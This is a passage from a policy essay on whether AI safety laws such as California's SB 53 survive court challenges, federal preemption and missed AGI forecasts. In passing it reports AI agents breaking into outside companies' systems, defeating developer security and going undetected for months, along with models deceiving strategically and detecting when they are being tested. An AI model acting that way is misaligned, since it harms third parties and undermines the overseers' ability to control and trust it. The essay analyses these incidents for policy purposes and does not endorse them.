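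Companies can also gain a lot before a court makes a final decision. A court order has stopped California from enforcing the climate-risk law since November 2025, a year before the Ninth Circuit issued its opinion. A similar order against SB 53 in early 2028 could suspend its requirement for risk summaries during what might be the most dangerous period of AI development.

### A lawsuit in 2029

Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2029, and a large developer sues to avoid publishing summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. In the first version of this case, the state law requiring the summaries contains this finding: "Artificial general intelligence is expected by 2027, and the public needs these reports before it arrives."

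The developer would argue that the state justified the duty by predicting an event that did not happen. It would cite *Chastleton* and *Carolene Products* to argue that a law can't keep compelling speech after its reason has expired. It would add that the finding implies a temporary need, since the legislature wanted the reports before a particular event in a particular year.

The state would reply that the finding was true, because serious forecasters expected AGI around 2027. It would cite *Turner* to argue that legislators needed only good evidence when they passed the law. It would add that a late AGI would be just as dangerous as an early one, so the public would still need the reports. Finally, it would point to the Hugging Face attack and other incidents of 2026 as proof that the danger didn't depend on AGI.

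That last argument is the best one, but the wording of the finding would weaken it. The state could defend the law with any reason it liked under rational-basis review. But the Supreme Court held in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) that under intermediate scrutiny, judges can't invent better reasons for the state, and the state must show that the harms it claims are real. The state's lawyers could still present the 2026 incidents, but the developer would call them an afterthought.

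A developer bringing the same lawsuit against SB 53 couldn't quote a failed prediction, since the legislature wrote only that advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic risks. It would have to argue that, after four years, the mere possibility of such risks isn't enough to justify compelled speech, especially if California's yearly incident reports were nearly empty. It would compare the risk summaries to the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. It might also propose less restrictive methods, such as sending the summaries privately to the state or having the state test models itself.

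California would answer with its finding, unrelated to AGI, that some companies' voluntary reports were inadequate. SB 53 doesn't dictate what a model says, and the state could compare it with the securities laws, which make companies disclose information and leave investors to judge it. Akerman, a law firm, makes this comparison for Illinois SB 315 and contrasts that law with an earlier Colorado AI act. In another lawsuit, xAI complained that the Colorado act would require it to change the training and outputs of its Grok model (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026)).

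California's weakest argument would be that the summaries are linked to a commercial transaction. The legislature wrote mostly about protecting the public and only briefly mentioned consumers and competition. To get intermediate scrutiny, the state would need to show that the summaries help customers decide which model to buy or trust. This seems possible, since a bank choosing a model to run its computer systems would surely want to know whether the model had escaped its developer's controls. California would have the same problem if AGI had arrived in 2027.

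Both laws would almost certainly survive rational-basis review, and both would probably fail strict scrutiny. The false forecast would therefore matter most under intermediate scrutiny, where SB 53 would have a reasonable chance of surviving and the law with the dated finding would have a somewhat lower chance. Even there, a law can survive one bad reason if it has several good ones. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the evidence didn't support it, but still allowed emissions reporting based on the state's other two reasons.

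### When the finding is the legal trigger

A finding matters far more when a statute requires an agency to make it before regulating. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards for vehicle emissions that, in its judgment, contribute to pollution that endangers public health or welfare. The EPA made that judgment about greenhouse gases in 2009, in its "endangerment finding."

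The EPA withdrew the finding on February 12, 2026, although Congress had not changed the statute. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains that without the finding, the agency has no authority under that part of the act to limit vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions, so it repealed the limits too. The limits went back to the 2012 model year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*.

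The EPA didn't base this decision on failed climate predictions, although Trump had mocked those predictions in speeches. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* says the administration chose to argue about what the Clean Air Act authorizes instead of debating climate science. This was probably a sensible legal choice, because the EPA would have needed evidence to show the science was wrong, whereas a court can interpret a statute without deciding anything about the climate. Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission*, consider the decision contrary to both science and law.

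A group of 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 19, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The repeal still took effect on April 20 (Chemnick (2026), *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). On July 29, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that the EPA had also called regulation futile, and had changed the analysis behind that claim after public comment had closed (Menton (2026), *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). By mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main written arguments, according to the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That?.

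None of the three state AI laws has a trigger like this. SB 53 relies on its computing threshold, and no official has to declare AI dangerous. If a future law imposed duties only after an agency found that AGI was near, a missed date would give the agency's next head an easy reason to withdraw the finding. Opponents could then end the duties without winning a vote in the legislature, although the agency would have to defend the withdrawal in court.

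### Recitals in European courts

The EU's Court of Justice treats recitals, the statements in a law's preamble, much as American courts treat findings. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding force and can't override the articles. But recitals help judges interpret unclear articles, because the Court considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording. LawAI uses this approach to argue that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents should cover major cyberattacks by a model, despite the definition's narrow wording. A prediction in a recital could therefore influence how broadly judges read a duty, but the duty would still apply if the prediction proved wrong.

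A developer could also argue that the AI Act is disproportionate. EU judges ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim and whether a less burdensome one would work as well. They give legislators wide discretion on complex questions and usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

The Court addressed uncertain forecasts in *Jippes* (2001), in which a Dutch animal owner challenged the EU's ban on preventive vaccination against foot-and-mouth disease. The Court upheld the ban and said that when legislators can't accurately foresee a rule's effects, judges should criticize their assessment only if it was manifestly wrong given the information available at the time. A prediction that looked reasonable in 2024 would pass that test even if it proved false in 2028.

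The Court does sometimes consider later events. In *Schrems* (2015), it struck down a European Commission decision that American companies adequately protected Europeans' personal data, and said that judges had to take account of what had happened since that decision. The Commission's decision was about conditions in another country, which the Commission was supposed to keep checking. The AI Act's duties don't depend on when AGI arrives, so a developer would gain little by proving that AGI was late.

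## Would the race for AI leadership undo these laws whatever happens to the forecasts?

The race for AI leadership could undo these laws, and it has already undone some other AI rules. Since January 2025, the White House, Colorado and the European Union have each revoked, replaced or postponed AI rules. They cited growth, cost and competition, not a missed AGI date. The state frontier AI laws have survived so far, but the leading bills in Congress in 2026 would override them.

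### Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden issued a long executive order on AI. One part required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. California later chose the same threshold.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement directing agencies to find and undo anything done under the old order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. They made that promise a month after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, too early for anyone to say that a 2027 forecast had failed.

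An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to undo, because nobody else has to vote. The revocation may also have encouraged the states to act. Governor Pritzker cited federal inaction when he signed the Illinois law. But California's legislature had passed an even stricter bill in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, so it evidently didn't need the encouragement. (Governor Newsom vetoed that one.)

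### Three attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. They also objected to making companies comply with as many as fifty different sets of rules.

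On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The moratorium's opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. These present harms probably influenced more senators than AGI did.

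Arguments from short timelines also helped protect state laws from Congress. That June, Dario Amodei argued in The New York Times that a ten-year ban on state laws was far too blunt because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. This argument will be harder to use again if the world looks much the same by mid-2027.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans made another attempt in November. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense act but failed.

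On December 11 Trump acted without Congress, signing an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list risked losing some of their broadband money. His stated reason was that American companies could win the race only if they were free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. The list was to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, a description that could fit SB 53.

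The order has had little effect on the frontier AI laws in its first year. Only Congress or a court, not a president, can override a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, Illinois enacted its stricter law in July, and California sued OpenAI in November. The order may have discouraged legislators from introducing other bills, which would be hard to detect. Its clearest target was Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the state's AI Act, according to Enterprise DNA, a technology training company.

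### Colorado's law never took effect

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to run risk-management programs and assess the software's effects before relying on it. Legislators were responding to a problem they believed already existed, so the law did not depend on a forecast.

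Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act while complaining of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He soon set up a working group to revise it. EPIC points out that he also backed the ten-year federal moratorium, although it would have blocked his state's law.

Colorado's legislature first moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, Lowenstein Sandler reports. Then xAI sued, and the state attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after the judge had ruled on the company's request to block it. On May 14, less than seven weeks before the start date, Governor Polis signed a replacement that both chambers had passed by overwhelming majorities. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the original act will never take effect.

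The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. The remaining rules mostly give rights to individuals. A company must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain why within 30 days, and they can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

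A rejected job applicant in Colorado will learn that software was involved, but the employer won't have to check beforehand whether the software is biased. Even the remaining duties may start late, because the attorney general's promise not to enforce the original law also covers any replacement passed in the same session.

Polis's office said the new law would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). This is the race argument with other states as the rivals instead of China. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so the lawsuit and the federal pressure probably sped up a change that was coming anyway.

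### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act treats two kinds of system as high-risk: stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and systems built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for both in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide that the service has since updated, lists the final dates.

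| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Start of the Commission's enforcement against general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus became law on July 27, six days before the first group of duties would have applied.

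The official reasons are in the law's recitals, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces. Technical standards, national authorities and the bodies that were to check products were all late, which made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The standards set out in detail how a company can meet the law's general requirements. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

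This is a better reason for delay than a race with China, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement if nobody has settled how to test for it. But the Commission also wanted to help European companies compete. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the proposal to a February 2025 plan to make the EU more competitive by cutting unnecessary regulatory burdens.

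Doubts about AGI don't explain the decision. In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. Her Commission proposed the delay six months later.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, reports that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, which is true except for one duty. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and the Omnibus reduced this to taking measures that support such understanding. The EU also added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans address present harms too, but they place little burden on most companies, and few politicians would want to oppose them.

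Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. The high-risk duties are still in the law, so companies will face much the same costs in December 2027. If the remaining standards aren't ready by then, the EU will have the same reason to postpone again. Companies would be asking for that second delay during 2027, as the date of the AGI forecasts approached, so people could easily mistake a delay caused by late standards for a response to the forecasts.

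### Are dated justifications the main danger?

Changes to AI laws in Colorado and the EU suggest that relying on a predicted date for AGI is not the main danger to these laws. Colorado's act addressed discrimination by software already in use, yet legislators replaced it before it took effect. The EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit software but kept the timetable for its rules on general-purpose models, which are much more closely related to worries about AGI.

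The cost of compliance explains these outcomes better than the race for AI leadership does. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, hospitals and software firms across the economy, while frontier AI laws apply to a handful of rich developers. This fits the research on repeal, which found that laws provoke a backlash when they burden groups that are already organized.

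These cases can't show that it is harmless to justify a law by a predicted date for AGI. None of the frontier AI laws is justified that way, and the predicted date hasn't passed, so nobody has seen how such a law would fare. But several AI rules have already lost their force because of competition, while the damage from a missed date is still a prediction.

### The bills in Congress

Preemption returned to Congress in 2026, this time together with safety rules. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about their use.

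According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senate negotiators and Anthropic each followed with a proposal in the fall.

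| Proposal | Main safety rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; fines of up to $1 million per day | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, and audits by licensed evaluators | Overrides frontier AI laws |
| Senate draft (September) | Developers must design models to prevent catastrophes; the government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws, with no text published |
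| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Outside assessments, but evaluators certify themselves; the government needs a court order to block a model | Overrides frontier AI laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The House sponsors cited both safety and competition. Trahan said the threats from AI "are here and growing by the day", which is a reason based on present conditions. She also promised not to smother American innovation. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte wanted the United States to remain the global leader in AI.

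Preemption of this kind could leave the public better protected. Under the June draft, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. SB 53 would lose its force, but most of its duties would continue in federal law. The draft would suspend the state laws rather than repeal them, so they could apply again after three years unless Congress extended the override.

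Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. States could no longer respond to a new danger if Congress was slow, and a developer that wanted to escape these duties would need to persuade only the federal government.

Less is known about the Senate negotiations among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report that they disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. That month some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

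Anthropic's draft shows how even a company that favors regulation can weaken it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators would not need a license, so they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. Only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and on AI that escapes its developer's controls. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language.

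None of these proposals had become law by early December. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will expire and somebody will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the committee that handles AI.

A Democratic majority makes a ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them very unlikely. But any bill still needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump wants to stop the states from regulating AI, and many Democrats want federal safety rules, so the obvious deal would create federal rules and preempt state ones. SB 53 could therefore lose its force in 2027 through a deal that many of its supporters had voted for. If the talks continued into 2028 without AGI, companies would probably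 ask for the same preemption and offer weaker rules in return.

### The best case for cutting back

The most convincing argument for these rollbacks is that compliance costs weigh most on small companies, so rules meant to restrain powerful companies can end up protecting them. The European Commission estimates that, for some systems, complying with the high-risk rules costs between €23,850 and €40,400 each, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A bank with 20 such systems would pay roughly €480,000 to €810,000, which it could easily afford. A five-person company with one product might have to delay hiring somebody. If the rules are also unclear, the small company has to pay lawyers to guess what they mean, while its larger rivals already employ lawyers.

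State laws also face a democratic objection, which is that they let Californian legislators make policy for people in other states, who can't vote them out. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so it will usually follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

The argument from competition with China is strongest if the American lead is short. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a rule that delays every American release by three months could eliminate much of that lead. The world's most capable models might then come from companies that are not subject to American law.

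These are good arguments against some rules, but they are much weaker against SB 53. California's law puts its main duties only on the largest developers and doesn't make them wait for permission to release a model. The patchwork is also less of a problem than it sounds, since the three state laws share a template. The yearly audits in Illinois will cost more, but still very little compared with training a frontier model. Competition is a far more serious objection to Sanders and Casar's proposed pause, which would stop advanced American development while Chinese companies continued.

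### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and can restore them after it has won. Abiri argues that this strategy makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- **The lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.
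- **Rules slow companies down.** Abiri cites a trial of voluntary federal guidelines in which 67 percent of participants found that the guidelines streamlined their work, and a study in which financial technology firms raised 15 percent more money after entering a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets firms test products under supervision.
- **Winning makes the country safer.** Abiri expects deregulation to spread tools for hacking and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

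The evidence on the first assumption can support either side. A small gap suggests that speed won't secure a lasting lead, but it also means that a short delay could lose one. The evidence on the second is weak because voluntary guidelines cost less than binding duties, and a sandbox often works by relaxing the usual rules, so its success is little evidence that strict regulation is good for business.

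The third reply is the strongest. In an ordinary arms race, each country gains by dropping its rules whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both kept them. The remedy is an agreement between the countries to keep their rules. But Abiri's claim implies that dropping the rules harms a country even if its rival keeps them. The attack on Hugging Face offers some support, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company based in the United States, and an American lead over China did not prevent it.

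If Abiri is right, a country should keep its safety rules even without a treaty. But deregulation can continue whether or not politicians find the race argument convincing. Abiri attributes that argument's popularity to companies that prefer freedom to oversight and politicians who prefer simple stories, and neither preference depends on evidence about AI.

### What a missed date would do to the race argument

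Claims that AGI is near have probably strengthened the case for deregulation as well as the case for safety laws. Marcus quotes Casey Mock, who writes a technology newsletter, on what happened when American officials "got access to technology they'd been told was the hinge of history". Their example is the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who turned to OpenAI when Amodei refused to let Anthropic's models be used for mass surveillance or for drones that attack without human control. Marcus blames this partly on years of warnings about imminent AGI.

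It is hard to know how much the warnings mattered, since a government would want powerful military software anyway. But believing that AGI is close does make safety rules harder to accept. Suppose a safety review delays a model by three months. If AGI is one year away, that is a quarter of the remaining time, and a government that believes the winner takes everything will find the delay intolerable. If AGI is ten years away, the same delay is only 2.5 percent of the remaining time. A missed date would therefore weaken the most extreme reason for scrapping safety rules.

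But the race argument doesn't depend on AGI. Trump signed his order against state AI laws four months after Sacks and Krishnan dismissed forecasts of imminent AGI. Officials can also want American companies to sell the most chips and software, create jobs and keep share prices high, and these reasons to race would all still apply after 2027.

The race argument also has a date. According to Abiri, OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". If American companies were still ahead in 2030, their lobbyists would probably credit light regulation for the lead rather than conclude that they had exaggerated the danger.

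A missed date would probably do the most harm to the drastic measures on each side, a ten-year ban on state laws and a pause on development.

The race could threaten the state laws more if the forecasts proved right. If AGI seemed months away in late 2027, with a Chinese company close behind, the federal government would have its strongest reason yet to take control from the states. It might impose much stricter rules than California's, or tell American developers to go as fast as they could.

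## Do laws justified by present capabilities last longer?

Laws justified by what AI can already do probably last somewhat longer than laws justified by a predicted date for AGI, though nobody has measured the difference. A capability-based reason can't be proved wrong by a date passing, and people who disagree about AGI can all accept it. Its main weakness is that the evidence may come late. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly for lack of evidence. In September 2026, after AI models had broken into other organizations' computers, he asked for advice on reviving several of the bill's measures.

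### Why present evidence is easier to defend

Opponents can call a finding about the 2026 break-ins old or unimportant, but they can't wait for it to become false.

People can also check a claim about present capabilities. A judge or a journalist can read the logs of an attack, and a laboratory can rerun a test, whereas no one can check a forecast until its date arrives. The same checks help legislators review a law. If defenses can usually stop newer models from hacking, the legislature has a reason to narrow the duty.

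Someone who expects AGI next year and someone who thinks it is impossible can vote for the same law about hacking. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI, supported two California bills on AI auditors and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. More evidence that models are dangerous wouldn't resolve that objection. Colorado legislators replaced their law on biased software before it took effect, even though it addressed a present harm.

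### SB 1047 and SB 53

In SB 1047, the legislature found that, without proper human control, "future development" in AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction and tools for cyberattacks. The findings, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), mention no year, but they also cite no evidence. The bill placed heavy duties on developers, who had to be able to shut a model down promptly, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

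Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) made three main objections to the bill. It selected models by the cost and amount of computing, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. It was also "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Newsom still agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence, saying that leading AI experts had helped write it.

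Newsom then asked three academics to lead an expert report. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did not endorse or oppose any bill, but they described how the evidence had changed since the veto:

- OpenAI had rated the risk from its models as medium for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and acting without human oversight.
- Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.
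- OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.
- Models from many companies had shown signs of strategic deception.

Bommasani and colleagues treated AGI as uncertain and noted that experts disagree about whether anyone can build it and when. They also argued that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

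Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credits the expert report for many of the ideas behind the law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in the findings | Future AI "may" help create weapons | Advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic risks |
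| Evidence in the findings | None | The expert report and legislative testimony |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations |
| Outside audits | Every year from January 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden, but large developers must publish risk assessments |

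Two of Newsom's three objections also apply to SB 53, which selects models by computing power and imposes the same duties wherever people use a model. Only his objection about evidence had been answered by 2025. Even that objection was partly a request for a better forecast, because an analysis of AI's "trajectory" includes where its abilities are heading.

SB 53's lighter duties probably contributed at least as much to its success as its better evidence did. The legislature had dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the industry had fought hardest. Comparing the two bills can't separate these effects, and neither bill relied on a date for AGI, so they are only indirect evidence about dated laws.

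### The incidents of 2026

From July to September 2026, California officials learned of a series of break-ins by AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four cases, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

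On September 9 Newsom signed the two bills that OpenAI had supported. SB 813 lets the state recognize independent organizations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to hire these assessors or auditors, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out.

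Nine days later the governor issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It told officials to have the groundwork for the registry ready by December 1, 2027, 13 months before the legislature's deadline. It also asked for recommendations, within two months, on four changes to the law:

- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories of large developers
- having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
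- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- making companies report more cases in which they lose control of a model

SB 1047 had contained some version of most of these. Its definition of a reportable incident, for instance, covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt or deceived. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's definition. The attack would probably have met SB 1047's more easily, though OpenAI could still have argued about how much the risk had increased, or whether the model was large enough for the bill to cover.

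Newsom's stated reasons had changed more than the measures had. In the order, he cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He didn't mention AGI or forecast when anything would happen. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) names the Hugging Face attack and quotes him as wanting to act "before it's too late". So a politician can create urgency without predicting a date, at least while the incidents are recent.

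The incidents also made it harder to accuse Newsom of inconsistency. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* had argued that an AI order he signed in March 2026 lacked the analytical foundation he had demanded in his veto. The September order would be less open to that criticism, because several of the companies had admitted to the incidents that prompted it.

On November 18 the state published its recommendations, which went further than the order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes four main proposals. The state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards. Independent testing would be mandatory throughout a model's training and use. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs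 its own successor without human input.

The first three proposals follow fairly directly from the incidents, but the cap depends much more on a prediction. The escapes from tests showed that models can hack, but not that they can design better models by themselves. Newsom's office gave no year for this danger, so the cap wouldn't be tied to a predicted date. But if the automation of AI research stalled, the cap would be the easiest part of the package to attack.

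None of the November proposals is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

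### The cost of waiting for proof

SB 1047's yearly audits would have started on January 1, 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor might not have noticed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but California didn't require an audit then and still doesn't at the end of 2026. Newsom's insistence on better evidence led to a law that was easier to defend, but it delayed the stricter measures by about two years.

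If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years. A legislature that waited two years for proof could be writing rules for models that no longer resembled the ones in its evidence. If AGI arrived in 2027, legislators might not get that proof until the emergency had begun.

Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. Skladany adds in *Adaptive AI Laws* that larger problems are harder to stop because they involve more people and take more resources to fix.

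Capability-based laws can be justified before anyone is hurt, since a test can show that a model could help make a weapon before anyone tries to use it that way. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is meant to generate such evidence. This works only if the tests are good. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, in which case a test may make a model look safer than it is.

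Evidence about capabilities also goes out of date. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that models couldn't carry out multi-day programming projects on their own. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for the best public models had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days. A law won't be repealed because the finding behind it understates the danger, but it may be too weak.

A quiet period is a greater threat to the law's survival. Anthropic could prevent a repeat of its four incidents by configuring its tests correctly, but its models would be just as good at hacking. If every company did this and California received no serious reports in 2028 and 2029, opponents could say that the problem behind the law had been a few badly configured computers, which engineers had fixed. Supporters would have to explain that the models could still hack, without a recent incident to cite.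 A quiet period could therefore weaken the case for a law based on present capabilities much as a missed date weakens the case for one based on a predicted date, though more slowly.

### Using the moment

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of why governments suddenly act on a problem they have long ignored. It describes three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have prepared, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and advocates who have a proposal ready can get it passed.

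California in September 2026 fits this account well. The break-ins were the problem. The proposals came from SB 1047 and the expert report. The politics were favorable because the public was alarmed, some company leaders were asking for a slowdown, and Newsom, a likely candidate for president in 2028, could contrast himself with Trump.

Without a crisis, a dated forecast may be the only thing that makes a legislature hurry, and a slightly weaker law may be better than none. SB 1047 was also written to prepare for models that did not yet exist. If everyone had waited for proof, fewer proposals would have been ready when legislators became willing to act. Still, the legislature passed SB 1047 without a date in its findings, and the incidents, rather than a forecast, changed the governor's mind.

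### Three ways to plan for uncertainty

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and paying for tests. They distrust laws based on predictions, such as a 1992 act of Congress on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They make the same complaint about SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

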